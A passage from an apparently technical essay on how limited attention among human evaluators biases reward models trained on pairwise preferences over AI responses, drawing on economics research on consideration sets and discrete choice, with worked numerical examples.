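| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.75 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.75 = 60% |

In the second case, B is better but most evaluators miss it. A Bradley–Terry model would put A ahead by 0.41 either way.

Now give evaluators a "no choice" button, which they press when they notice neither answer, and add a third answer, D, which summarises the evidence without citing anything. Suppose that B is best, D second and A worst, and that evaluators notice them with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The worst answer attracts the most attention. Comparing all three pairs gives these results:

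| Pair | Votes | No choice |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 36%, B 40% | 24% |
| A and D | A 30%, D 50% | 20% |
| B and D | B 40%, D 30% | 30% |

An analyst who sees only this table can recover everything else. Evaluators make no choice when they miss both answers, so each "no choice" rate is the product of two probabilities of missing an answer. Manzini and Mariotti combine the three rates to isolate one answer:

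$$\gamma_A = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{P(\text{none} \mid A,B)\;P(\text{none} \mid A,D)}{P(\text{none} \mid B,D)}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.20}{0.30}} = 0.6.$$

The same calculation gives noticing probabilities of 0.4 for B and 0.5 for D. We can then rank the answers because evaluators choose the better answer in a pair whenever they notice it, so its share equals its noticing probability, whatever the rival. B gets 40% against both A and D, so it is better than both. D gets 50% against A but only 30% against B, so it ranks second.

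The vote shares don't determine which answer is better. If evaluators noticed A with probability 0.7, A would beat B by 42% to 40%, even though B would be the better answer.

This method requires comparing each response with more than one other, but a typical reward-modelling dataset compares each with only one. If we had a "no choice" button but only the first row of the table, we could also suppose that A is better, that evaluators notice it with probability 0.36, and that they notice B with probability 0.625. These assumptions give the same 36%, 40% and 24%. We would have to compare A and B with a third answer to tell which one's share stays constant.

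Horan (2018), in *Random Consideration and Choice*, studies the case where nobody records when people choose nothing. In this version of the model, people who notice no options look again until they notice at least one. Horan proves that choices from menus of two and three options are enough to identify both the preference ranking and the probability of noticing each option.

In the example, the forced votes would be 53% for B against A, 62.5% for D against A and 57% for B against D. The same results would occur if A were best, B second and D worst, with noticing probabilities of 0.31, 0.50 and 0.75 respectively. A vote on all three answers at once would distinguish the two explanations, because A would get 20% under the original ranking and 34% under the alternative.

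Under the original ranking, the odds of choosing B over A are 10 to 9 when the menu has only those two and 20 to 9 when D is added. An evaluator who notices D will never choose A, but will still choose B if they notice it. Evaluators notice D half the time, so adding it halves A's chance of being chosen relative to B's, which doubles the odds. Adding A or B to a menu of the other two would leave the odds between those two unchanged, so D must be the middle answer in the ranking.

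It is hard to defend the assumption that an evaluator notices each of two long answers on one screen independently. An evaluator may read the first answer, like it and stop, so noticing the first makes them less likely to notice the second. Someone in a hurry may miss both. Cattaneo and colleagues show that a wrong model of attention can badly mislead, using a constructed example of an online shopper. The shopper's choices exactly fit a rival model, logit attention, which gives each possible consideration set a weight, yet the fitted model ranks the shopper's favourite product last. Assuming only monotonic attention gives the correct ranking of the other two products and leaves the favourite unranked.

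### Bounds without a model of attention

Some conclusions don't require a theory of what evaluators notice, only an estimate of how many considered both responses. Suppose that 80 of 100 evaluators did, and that 70 of the 100 chose A. If all 20 inattentive evaluators chose A, then 50 of the 80 attentive ones did, or 62.5%. If none of the inattentive evaluators chose A, then 70 of the 80 attentive ones did, or 87.5%. More generally, if a share $q$ considered both and a share $p$ chose A, the share of attentive evaluators who prefer A lies between

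$$\frac{p-(1-q)}{q} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{p}{q},$$

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. The bounds allow evaluators to disagree with each other, and allow attention to be related to preference in any way.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes would give a reward gap of 0.85, but the gap for attentive evaluators could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.95. The range is wider if we include what the inattentive evaluators would have preferred after considering both responses. Between 50% and 90% of the whole group could then prefer the response that received more votes.

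In the earlier example of evaluators who skipped comparisons, we knew whose votes were missing. Here the inattentive evaluators vote too, and we can't tell from the data which votes are theirs. If $q$ is unknown but at least 80%, the range stays the same, because higher values of $q$ only narrow it. If $q$ could be anything, the range runs from 0% to 100%. To conclude that most attentive evaluators prefer A, we need $q$ to exceed $2(1-p)$. This threshold is 60% for a 70% majority and 86% for a 57% majority, so a narrow majority supports the conclusion only if few evaluators are inattentive.

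In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2021) also derive bounds without modelling how attention works, assuming only that each person considers some minimum number of options. On a long menu of insurance deductibles, this assumption can rule out many possible preferences. On a menu of two, the minimum must be either one, which allows everybody to be inattentive, or two, which assumes that nobody is, so the estimate of $q$ needs another source.

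The decoy test by Hosking and colleagues provides one such estimate, that crowdworkers gave at most about 6% of their ratings without looking. If 94% of evaluators considered both responses, a 70% majority for A would mean that between 68% and 74% of the attentive evaluators preferred it. For evaluators like these, overlooking a whole response may have little effect on the result. The bounds don't account for evaluators who read both responses but missed the false citation, because they count as attentive.

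### An experiment with every menu

Few datasets contain the menus that these theorems require. Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) collected one for *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* through an online experiment in which 2,135 people made 12,297 choices. Between them, the participants faced every possible menu from the set of options. They had to solve a simple task to understand the options. The researchers varied the task's difficulty across three levels while keeping the menu the same, and each participant faced all three levels. Participants could also choose a default option, which was worse than the others but took no effort to understand.

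The researchers first tested the standard full-attention model, allowing preferences to differ from person to person, and rejected it for the combined data. They could not reject logit attention with varied preferences. They rejected Manzini and Mariotti's independent noticing, also with varied preferences, at the two lower difficulty levels but not at the highest.

When the researchers tested each difficulty level separately, the full-attention model fitted the choices well at the highest and lowest levels. But it required different preferences at each, even though the options were identical and only the effort of understanding them had changed. Under logit attention, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that preferences were the same at every difficulty. Assuming full attention had made a change in attention look like a change in preferences. A reward model could make the same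 error with answers that are hard to check, and still predict evaluators' choices accurately.

A 2019 draft of *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2023) estimated that when the task was hardest, up to 24% of people chose a worse option than they would have with full attention, compared with 17% at medium difficulty and 4% when it was easiest. These figures depend on logit attention being the right model.

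An analyst who assumes only monotonic attention can infer preferences when adding an option to a menu raises another option's share. The researchers found this pattern only at medium difficulty. In the other two conditions, such an analyst would have learned nothing about preferences, even with every menu available.

### Breaking longer menus into pairs

Evaluators sometimes choose from or rank several responses, but this may not supply the missing menus, because reward models usually assume that the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is on the menu. This assumption is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Bradley–Terry model uses it to extend to longer menus, where each response's probability of being chosen is proportional to $e^{r}$.

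Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that inferring preferences from choices can go wrong even if annotators read every response. They asked GPT-3.5, which tended to give concise answers, and GPT-4, which tended to give more informative ones, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. When a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's answers, the reward model correctly scored those answers higher if each set of answers had one from each model, but it scored GPT-3.5's higher if each set had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

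The three similar answers split the vote. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the informative style and pick at random among the three answers that have it. Each of those answers gets about 23% of the choices, while the concise answer gets 30%. The reward model therefore scores the concise answer 0.25 higher than each informative one. If annotators had compared the concise answer with only one informative answer, the informative answer would have scored 0.85 higher.

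Xu and colleagues found that this flaw is not pronounced in the standard method, which trains on pairs, but splitting a choice from a longer menu into pairs doesn't remove it. Each time an annotator chooses the concise answer, it gets three wins over informative answers, but each time an annotator chooses an informative answer, the concise one gets only one loss. Among 100 annotators, the concise answer wins 90 of these comparisons and loses 70, which gives the same misleading gap of 0.25.

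Full rankings would restore the 70:30 ratio in this example, because the 70 annotators who like informative answers would rank all three above the concise one, producing 210 wins to 90. But rankings have a different weakness when attention is limited. An evaluator who reads two of the four responses and puts the others at the bottom in no particular order still generates a comparison between the two unread ones. A reward model trained on the resulting pairs gives that comparison the same weight as the rest.

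Vote-splitting could also mislead an analyst using Horan's method, because adding a near-copy of one answer changes the odds between the original and its rivals, much as overlooking an answer does. But vote-splitting can't produce a false sign under monotonic attention, because it only lowers an answer's share.

Breaking menus into pairs can erase that sign. Suppose 100 evaluators choose among A, B and C, and 50 choose A, 40 choose B and 10 choose C. Another 100 choose between A and B, and 40 choose A. A's share is ten points higher when C is on the menu, which reveals that A is better than C. If a developer splits the first group's choices into pairs and pools them with the second group's, A has 90 wins over B and 100 losses. A Bradley–Terry model fits that record with a gap of about 0.1 in B's favour, and the pooled data no longer show that A did better when C was available. Recording the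 full menu with each choice would keep this information without any extra labelling.

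## Can unequal reactions to the two responses separate attention from value?

A developer can make either response in a pair better or worse, whereas removing one would leave nothing to choose between. Economists study the same kind of variation through prices. A change in a product's price can affect both how attractive people find the product and how likely they are to look at it. To separate the two effects, researchers usually rely on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable changes attention but not value, or value but not attention. They might assume, for example, that advertising affects sales only by telling people that a product exists. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl consider many of these assumptions questionable. They prove that the two effects can be separated without them in two common models of limited attention, because inattention can make people react more strongly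 to a change in one option than to an equal change in another.

### When everyone considers everything

Suppose shoppers consider every cereal on the shelf. If cereal A's price rises by a cent, the shoppers who switch to B are those who had A barely ahead of B, with everything else further behind. If B's price rises by a cent instead, the shoppers who switch to A are those who had B barely ahead of A. For a small enough change, the two groups are the same size. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the prices, and $s^*_A$ and $s^*_B$ for the shares of shoppers who choose A and B when everyone considers everything. Then

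$$\frac{\partial s^*_B}{\partial p_A} = \frac{\partial s^*_A}{\partial p_B}.$$

This is the counterpart of what economists call Slutsky symmetry. In slides from October 2019, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that symmetry even when tastes for different products are correlated, and without using the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Their proof requires shoppers to care as much about a cent on A's price as about a cent on B's. Under the same conditions, raising every price by the same amount changes nobody's choice, because the products' relative appeal stays the same.

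### When some people stick with a default

Now suppose that A is an insurance plan that customers keep unless they actively switch. With probability $\mu(p_A)$, a customer considers every plan. Otherwise, they keep A without looking at the rest. This probability depends on A's price because a steep increase can prompt people to shop around. If B is any of the other plans, the observed shares are

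$$s_A = 1-\mu(p_A)+\mu(p_A)\,s^*_A, \qquad s_B = \mu(p_A)\,s^*_B.$$

A's price now affects demand for B in two ways. It changes how A compares with B, and it changes how many people make the comparison:

$$\frac{\partial s_B}{\partial p_A} = \mu\,\frac{\partial s^*_B}{\partial p_A} + \mu'(p_A)\,s^*_B.$$

B's price affects demand for A only among the people who are already comparing plans:

$$\frac{\partial s_A}{\partial p_B} = \mu\,\frac{\partial s^*_A}{\partial p_B}.$$

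Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the terms in $\mu$, because they are equal under full consideration. Only the change in attention remains. Since $s^*_B = s_B/\mu$, we can write it in terms of the observed share:

$$\frac{\partial s_B}{\partial p_A}-\frac{\partial s_A}{\partial p_B} = \mu'(p_A)\,s^*_B = \frac{d\log\mu}{dp_A}\,s_B.$$

Dividing by $s_B$ gives the proportional change in attention from quantities a researcher can observe. For example, suppose B has 10% of the market. Raising A's price by $10 increases B's share by 1.5 percentage points, while raising B's price by $10 increases A's share by 0.5 points. The one-point gap is a tenth of B's share, so the increase in A's price made customers about 10% more likely to consider all the plans.

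To get from changes in attention to its level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone shops around once the default becomes expensive enough. They then add up the changes between that point and the current price:

$$\mu(p_A) = \exp\left(-\int_{p_A}^{\infty}\frac{1}{s_B}\left[\frac{\partial s_B}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial s_A}{\partial p_B}\right]dp\right),$$

where $p$ runs over possible values of A's price.

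### Improving both responses

For a pair of AI responses, we can replace price with a measure of quality, $q_A$ and $q_B$. Any votes that A loses go to B, so the effect of B's quality on A's share is the exact opposite of its effect on B's own share. Under full consideration, improving A must therefore take as many votes from B as an equal improvement to B would win. If we improve both responses by the same amount, B's share should not change.

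If A is the default, B's share is $\mu(q_A)$ multiplied by the share it would get from evaluators who consider both. An equal improvement of size $t$ leaves that second share unchanged, so

$$\frac{s_B(q_A+t,\;q_B+t)}{s_B(q_A,\;q_B)} = \frac{\mu(q_A+t)}{\mu(q_A)}.$$

Suppose evaluators read A first and choose it unless it looks bad, in which case they also read B and pick the one they prefer. They choose B 45% of the time when both responses have quality 0 and 30% of the time when both have quality 1. The chance that an evaluator read both responses is therefore a third lower when both have quality 1.

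A Bradley–Terry model would put A ahead by 0.20 in the first pair and by 0.85 in the second, although the two responses improved equally. Adding a fixed bonus for whichever response appears first wouldn't solve this problem, because the model would still predict that B's share stays the same when both improve equally. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl give a similar warning about models that add a constant for each shop shelf.

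The two shares don't reveal how many evaluators considered both responses. The responses may differ in ways other than quality, such as tone, so attentive evaluators need not split evenly between them. Each row below fits the votes:

| Share of attentive evaluators who prefer B | Considered both at quality 0 | Considered both at quality 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 75% | 60% | 40% |
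| 90% | 50% | 33% |

We therefore know that attention fell by a third, but not which response attentive evaluators prefer. To find out, we could lower the quality of both responses until A was so bad that everyone read on. If B's share then levelled off at 50%, the second row would be correct.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl suggest testing the assumption behind this step by checking whether reactions become symmetric when the default is very unattractive. But symmetry would show only that attention had stopped changing. If one evaluator in five never reads past the first response, B's share will still level off, and if it levels off at 50%, then 62.5% of those who read both responses prefer B.

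We can assume a particular shape for the attention curve instead of relying on the extreme case. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that if attention follows a logistic curve, observing the shares and reactions at two different prices of the default is enough. In our example, we could measure B's share at a third quality level. If it were 10% when both responses had quality 2, the only logistic curve that fits would put attention at 90%, 60% and 20% for the three levels. A curve of a different shape could fit the same votes with attention at 100%, 67% and 22%, so which row of the table we accept depends on the shape we assume.

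### When each response has its own chance of attention

People may also overlook some options but not others. The alternative-specific model extends Manzini and Mariotti's independent noticing in two ways. The probability $\gamma_j$ of considering an option can now vary with that option's own attributes, such as its price, and people can differ in their preferences. In the main version, everyone considers the default A, and for any other option $j$,

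$$\frac{\partial s_A}{\partial p_j}-\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_A} = \frac{d\log\gamma_j}{dp_j}\,\big(s_A-s_A^{-j}\big).$$

Here $s_A^{-j}$ is A's share when option $j$ is so expensive that nobody buys it. With only two responses, A would then get every vote, so the term in brackets is minus B's share.

The test for a pair is therefore the same as before, but a change in B's share has a different explanation. In the first model, evaluators stopped after a good A. In the second, they became less likely to read B as it improved, perhaps because the better version was longer. One equal improvement can't distinguish the two models, so we could repeat the experiment with a better B and the same A. The default model would still predict a one-third fall, but the fall could be larger or smaller if attention depended on B's quality.

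Both effects can operate at once. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl combine the models, so that B's share in a pair is $\mu(q_A)\,\gamma_B(q_B)\,s^*_B$. Suppose that after both responses improve, the chance of reading past A falls from 90% to 60%, but the chance of then giving B serious attention rises from 60% to 90%. Either way, 54% of evaluators consider both responses. If they split evenly, B gets 27% of the votes before and after, and the test detects no inattention even though 46% of evaluators never considered both responses.

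More responses on the menu provide more comparisons of this kind, because each pair of responses supplies one equation at a given set of qualities. The unknowns are the rates at which attention changes:

| Responses on the menu | Equations | Unknowns, default model | Unknowns, alternative-specific model | Unknowns, combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
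| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Two responses are enough for either model alone, but the combined model needs three. With four responses, the combined model has two more equations than it needs, so it can be tested against the data. Solving it also requires the equations to be independent, and they may not be if two responses are perfect substitutes.

These counts apply only if evaluators always consider the default. If they might miss either response in a pair, the single equation has two unknowns. A "no choice" button could serve as a default that everyone considers, but its quality can't vary, so it adds no equations. In an August 2019 draft, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl show that the alternative-specific model needs at least three options besides the default in that case, and also when the default's quality affects how likely people are to consider each of the others.

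### A test with known consideration sets

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the alternative-specific model in an experiment where they knew which products people could choose from. They gave each of 149 Yale students $25 and asked them to make 50 choices among ten products from the university bookstore. Each screen showed only a random subset of the ten, at random prices, and students had to spend at least ten seconds on it. At the end, each student received the product they had picked in one randomly drawn choice and kept the rest of the $25.

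The researchers treated the products on the screen as the consideration set. They made higher-priced products more likely to appear, much as a shop might display its most profitable goods prominently. They then estimated the statistical models using only the prices of all ten products and the students' choices, without data on which products had appeared on the screens.

| Model | Effect of a $1 price increase on value |
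|---|---|
| Standard model, assuming students considered all ten products | −0.054 |
| Attention model, fitted by maximum likelihood | −0.196 |
| Attention model, fitted to the unequal reactions | −0.157 |
| Benchmark, using the products actually on the screen | −0.173 |

The standard model's estimate of the price effect was less than a third of the benchmark estimate. Expensive products appeared more often, so students chose them more often, which made students look less sensitive to price than they were in the benchmark. The standard model also underestimated how much students liked products that seldom appeared. One such product scored 1.41 below the reference product in the standard model, but 0.37 above it in the benchmark.

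The attention model corrected both errors, though its estimates for rare products were imprecise. Maximum likelihood put the same product 1.47 above the reference (standard error 0.54), and the other method put it 0.61 above (standard error 0.41). Their estimates of the effect of price on attention, 0.137 and 0.133, were also close to the true value of 0.15 set by the researchers.

The experiment shows that the method can recover preferences from real choices when the assumptions about attention are correct. A computer selected each product independently, as the model requires. People who decide for themselves what to read may not follow that rule. The experiment also used ten products rather than two, and thousands of random price combinations.

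Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also applied the combined model to Medicare Part D, the US drug insurance programme for older people. About 94% of their sample kept the previous year's plan. Assuming that everyone considered every plan, they needed a switching cost of $1,224 to explain why so few people switched. Allowing for inattention reduced this to $287 and implied that only about 15% of people considered any other plan in a given year.

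### Editing responses instead of changing prices

Text has no price for a researcher to randomise. Ordinary preference data contain pairs of good responses and pairs of bad ones, but these usually answer different prompts, so a difference in the share of evaluators choosing B could come from the subject or other features of the answers. A developer would therefore have to edit the responses. For the coffee question, they could add the same useful sentence about safe coffee intake to both A and B, then randomly assign evaluators to the original or the edited pair.

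The added sentence must be worth the same in both answers. In the 2019 draft, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl give the example of a warranty, whose value may depend on the value of the product it covers. Similarly, advice on safe amounts adds less value to an answer that already contains some. If A already has such advice and B doesn't, the edit will favour B and could hide a fall in attention.

Diminishing returns cause a similar problem when the responses start at different levels. Suppose the value of a response is the square root of the number of useful facts in it. If A has one fact and B has four, B is ahead by 1 in value and gets 73% of the votes. After we add five facts to each, B is ahead by only 0.55 and gets 63%. Someone who assumed that each fact had the same value would conclude that attention had fallen by 13%, although everyone read everything. Starting with equally good responses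 avoids this error as long as value depends on the number of facts in the same way for both.

The improvement must also be easy to see, because an evaluator can't decide to stop after A based on a quality they haven't noticed. The method therefore works better for clarity than for accuracy that evaluators have to check.

A developer also needs to know which response each evaluator treats as the default. The default can differ between evaluators, as long as the data record it. Suppose half the evaluators in our example start with A and half with B, and attentive evaluators split evenly. Whichever response comes second gets 45% of the votes at quality 0 and 30% at quality 1, but A and B each get 50% overall at both levels. Pooling the votes would hide the change in attention. Recording each response's screen position would solve this if everyone read in the same order, but some people may start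 on the right.

Another assumption is that the people who keep reading have the same preferences as those who stop. Suppose half the evaluators always read both responses and choose B 80% of the time. The other half choose B 20% of the time if they read both, but only half of them read both when A looks good. B's share then falls from 50% to 45%. This 10% drop suggests that attention also fell by 10%, but the share of evaluators who read both fell by 25%. The draft shows how to relax this assumption using a variable that changes the mix of people without changing how each type chooses, which requires an exclusion restriction again.

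Even a clear result could have another cause. Suppose everyone reads both responses but skims the second, giving A's quality full weight and B's a weight of 0.35. If A starts 0.20 ahead for other reasons, B gets 45% of the votes when both responses have quality 0 and 30% when both have quality 1, as before. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl discuss a model of this kind, based on Xavier Gabaix's work, and explain how to tell it apart from theirs. Under skimming, the effect of A's quality would always be about 2.8 times the effect of B's, whereas under the default model the ratio would vary with the shares. Checking this would require varying the quality of A and B separately, at several levels.

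The effect may also be small for paid evaluators. If 94% of evaluators consider both responses even when A is good, in line with the decoy test by Hosking and colleagues, an equal improvement could lower B's share by at most three points, from 50% to 47%. A developer would need about 4,300 votes on each version for an 80% chance of detecting that fall, by a standard calculation, compared with about 160 for a fall from 45% to 30%.

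Some forms of inattention produce no asymmetry. If 40% of evaluators read only A, regardless of its quality, improving both responses equally won't change B's share, because the method detects only attention that varies with quality. The method can also miss rough processing. Xing motivates the attention multiplier with rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how much to find out by weighing the cost of information against the benefit of a better choice. In that theory, the multiplier is one divided by the cost of information, and the default tendency is zero if the two responses seem interchangeable before the evaluator reads them.

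An information cost of 10 gives the multiplier of 0.1 that cut B's share from 95% to 57% in the coffee example. Improving both responses equally leaves the difference in value unchanged, so B's share stays at 57%. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl acknowledge in a footnote that rational inattention between interchangeable options preserves symmetry. A pair of anonymous responses in random order is close to that case, so a developer could find that evaluators react perfectly equally to the two responses even when they have missed most of the difference in value between them.

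## Can the weight on a hidden quality, such as accuracy, be recovered?

Even evaluators who read both responses can miss a false citation, and unequal reactions to the two responses may not reveal it. To find out how much accuracy matters to them, we have to separate its weight from the attention they pay to it. Suppose the evaluators in the coffee example can see which answer is clearer but have to check which is more accurate. Write $\Delta x$ for B's lead in clarity, $\Delta z$ for its lead in accuracy, and $v$ and $w$ for the weights that fully informed evaluators would give to each. If evaluators take in only a fraction $m$ of the difference in accuracy, then

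$$\text{log-odds of choosing B} = v\,\Delta x + m\,w\,\Delta z.$$

The votes determine the product $mw$ but neither of its factors. If the product is 0.3, evaluators may perceive the full difference in accuracy and give accuracy a weight of 0.3, or perceive a tenth of the difference and give accuracy a weight of 3. Pairs with larger accuracy gaps don't help distinguish these cases, because doubling $\Delta z$ doubles the last term in both.

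This matters more than not knowing the scale of the whole reward, because clarity needs no checking and keeps its full weight. If $v$ is 1 and $w$ is 3, informed evaluators would give up three units of clarity for one of accuracy, but in a reward model fitted to the votes, one unit of accuracy would be worth only 0.3 units of clarity.

### Missing an error or not minding it

The formula treats all evaluators alike, but some may notice an error that others miss. Suppose 65% of evaluators choose the more accurate of two otherwise equal answers. They may all have noticed the error and cared a little about it. Or perhaps 30% noticed it and chose the more accurate answer, while the other 70% chose at random, which gives 30% + 35% = 65%. Or they may all have noticed it, but only 30% cared and the rest chose at random. Changing the task can rule out some of these explanations.

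| What the evaluators do | Original pair | Accuracy gap doubled | Error made visible to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notice and care a little | 65% | 78% | 65% |
| 30% notice and decide on it | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| All notice, but only 30% care | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65% share for the more accurate answer means a reward gap of 0.62. If everyone cares a little about accuracy, doubling the accuracy gap doubles the reward gap to 1.24 and raises the share to 78%. If 30% of people decide on accuracy alone, they already choose the more accurate answer every time, so a larger gap doesn't change their votes.

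Doubling the gap therefore can't distinguish evaluators who missed the error from those who didn't mind it. Only a task that makes the error visible to everyone can do that, because people who had missed it will now vote against it. The distinction affects what a developer should do, because the reward model gives accuracy far less weight than evaluators would want if they missed the error, whereas the votes already reflect their views if most of them don't care about it.

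Doubling the gap could also make the error easier to notice. If the share who notice rose from 30% to 55%, the accurate answer's share would rise to about 78%, the same as if everyone had always noticed the error and cared a little about it. Erdem, Campbell and Hole (2015), in *Accounting for attribute-level non-attendance in a health choice experiment*, note that most studies assume that people who ignore an attribute ignore it at every level. They study a model in which people can ignore an attribute at some levels but not others.

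### Surveys in which people ignore an attribute

Erdem and colleagues' work belongs to a large literature on surveys in which people choose between options such as train journeys, each described by a short list of attributes. Some respondents ignore an attribute when they choose, which researchers call attribute non-attendance. To measure how common this is, researchers often sort respondents into two groups for each attribute. They estimate a single weight for everyone in one group and set the weight to zero for everyone in the other. They then take the zero-weight group's share of respondents as the share who ignored the attribute.

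Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that this method confuses ignoring an attribute with caring little about it. A traveller who cares a tenth as much about fares as most do fits neither group well, but their choices are closer to those of someone who ignores fares, so the model tends to put them in the zero-weight group. One earlier study they cite implied that 90% of respondents ignored cost.

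Hess and colleagues reanalysed three surveys in which each person made eight or ten choices. They kept the zero group but let the weight vary from person to person in the other group:

| Survey | "Ignored" the fare, one weight for everyone else | "Ignored" the fare, weights allowed to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 368 rail and bus commuters | 44% | 0% |
| 996 rail commuters | 39% | 16% |
| 915 people in an airline's survey | 25% | 9% |

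They also estimated the weight in both groups instead of fixing one at zero. In the first survey, about half the commuters then put roughly a fourteenth as much weight on fares as the other half did, but that weight was still clearly different from zero. In all three surveys, a model in which tastes varied and nobody ignored anything fitted the choices better than the standard two-group model.

The estimated values depended heavily on the choice of model. For the 996 rail commuters, the standard model put the average value of saving an hour of travel at £5.96, excluding people it classed as ignoring the fare. Letting weights vary raised this to £13.23, and the model in which nobody ignored anything put it at £22.94. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on the shape they assumed for the distribution of tastes, and that some confusion between weak taste and non-attendance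 probably remains. *When Zeros Count* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz, 2022) examines the same problem in marketing.

Even a correct count of the people who put zero weight on a quality wouldn't show why they do. *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys* (Hess, 2014) reports that some researchers see non-attendance, or ignoring some of the information, as a sign that surveys overburden respondents. But a commuter whose employer pays for the ticket may have read every fare and found it irrelevant. Overlooking is a more likely explanation with AI responses than in these surveys, because nobody lists the number of false citations next to each answer the way a survey lists fares.

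### Comparisons based on the largest differences

A researcher who knew which features evaluators had used in each comparison could estimate the weights directly. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, study a model of this kind, in which people compare two items on only the features that stand out. Write $\tau(i,j)$ for the set of features that people use to compare items $i$ and $j$, $U_{ik}$ for the value of feature $k$ in item $i$, and $w_k$ for its weight. Then

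$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k \in \tau(i,j)} w_k\,(U_{ik}-U_{jk})\Big).$$

Bower and Balzano want to recover a ranking based on all the features, like the one a person would make if they considered every item at once. In the main version of their model, the features that stand out are those on which the two items differ most.

The motivating example comes from a study that asked people which of two US legislative districts had the more compact shape. Among three of the districts, X, Y and Z, people judged X more compact than Y in every comparison and Y more compact than Z in 67%, but X more compact than Z in only 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, X should beat Z at least as often as it beats Y. People may have used different features to judge different pairs.

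Bower and Balzano prove exactly when the choices identify the weights. Each pair gives a list of the differences between its two items, with zeros for the features that evaluators didn't use. Together, these lists must span the whole space of features, so that any change in the weights would change at least one comparison. If evaluators never use accuracy, its weight could be anything, but if they use it in some pairs, those pairs can reveal its full weight, even though accuracy has no effect on the other choices.

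Bower and Balzano trained the model on 5,150 real comparisons of districts and tested it on seven sets of longer rankings. On six of the seven, its rankings agreed with people's better than those of the ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. On a second real dataset, of shoe comparisons, the two models predicted choices about equally well.

The proof requires the researcher to know which features people used. Bower and Balzano chose the number of features for the districts by checking the model against separate rankings, so they relied on more than pairwise comparisons. Their rule would also be risky for hidden attributes. A fabricated article may be the largest difference between the coffee answers and still be the one evaluators are least likely to notice. If the model assumes that everyone used accuracy when only a few did, its estimate will again mix the weight on accuracy with attention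 to it.

### People who choose as if they knew everything

Economists have found a way to recover the weight without knowing who checked what. Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2025), in *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models that is Robust to Consumer Search*, a paper accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*, consider shoppers who can see some attributes of a product at once but have to click to find others. The value of option $j$ to a shopper is

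$$U_j = v\,x_j + w\,z_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the visible attribute, $z_j$ is the hidden one, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the shopper's personal liking for the option, which they know before they check anything. Everyone has the same weights $v$ and $w$. The aim is to find $w/v$, the hidden attribute's weight relative to the visible one's.

Abaluck and colleagues make four assumptions about how people search:

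- People check options in order of how good they expect them to be, judging by what they can see.
- Whether they check another option depends on how promising it looks and on the best option they have found so far. Finding a better one never makes them more likely to continue.
- They choose the best option they have checked, and never choose one they haven't checked.
- Checking an option fully reveals its hidden attribute, which the researcher also knows. People know everything else about the option beforehand.

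These assumptions allow for shoppers who stop at the first option that is good enough, who weigh the effort of each check against its likely benefit, or who check everything. The researcher doesn't have to know which kind the shoppers are.

The method relies on the option whose hidden attribute most exceeds what people would expect from its appearance. In the coffee example, this is B, whose article exists. The paper's central lemma is that anyone who checks this option chooses what they would have chosen with full information.

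To see why, suppose an evaluator checks B but misses the fact that A is better overall. A's hidden surprise is worse than B's, so A can be better overall only if it looked better to begin with. But then the evaluator would have checked A before B, and would have known that it was better. An evaluator can still make a mistake by checking A first, being satisfied with it, and never reaching B. B's share is therefore

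$$s_B = P(\text{B is better}) - P(\text{B is better, but the evaluator never checks it}).$$

If B's accuracy improves very slightly, the only evaluators who switch to B are those who check it and find the two answers almost equal in overall value. Since B has the better hidden surprise, A must have looked better to all of them at first, so they checked A before B. By the time they decided whether to check B, they knew A's overall value, and it no longer mattered how much of that value came from clarity rather than accuracy.

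So A affects the number of switchers only through its overall value, $v x_A + w z_A$. If we make A slightly more accurate, the number of switchers changes $w/v$ times as much as if we make it clearer by the same amount:

$$\frac{w}{v} = \frac{\partial^2 s_B / \partial z_B\,\partial z_A}{\partial^2 s_B / \partial z_B\,\partial x_A}.$$

For example, suppose B has 30% of the votes and a small improvement in its accuracy would win it another 2.0 percentage points. The same improvement would win B only 1.9 points if A were slightly clearer, and only 1.7 points if A were slightly more accurate. A's extra clarity reduces B's gain by 0.1 points and its extra accuracy reduces it by 0.3, so accuracy has three times the weight of clarity.

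To find $w$ itself, we also need $v$. Abaluck and colleagues estimate $v$ from menus where all the options have nearly the same hidden surprise. On such menus, the option that looks best is the best, so failing to check the others doesn't change the choice.

### Testing whether people were fully informed

The usual way to estimate $w/v$ is to divide the effect of B's accuracy on B's share by the effect of B's clarity. With full information, this gives the same answer as the ratio of second derivatives. If people have to search, the usual estimate tends to be too low, because everyone can respond to B's clarity but only those who check B can respond to its accuracy. A usual estimate well below the ratio of second derivatives is therefore a sign that people didn't know the accuracy of every option.

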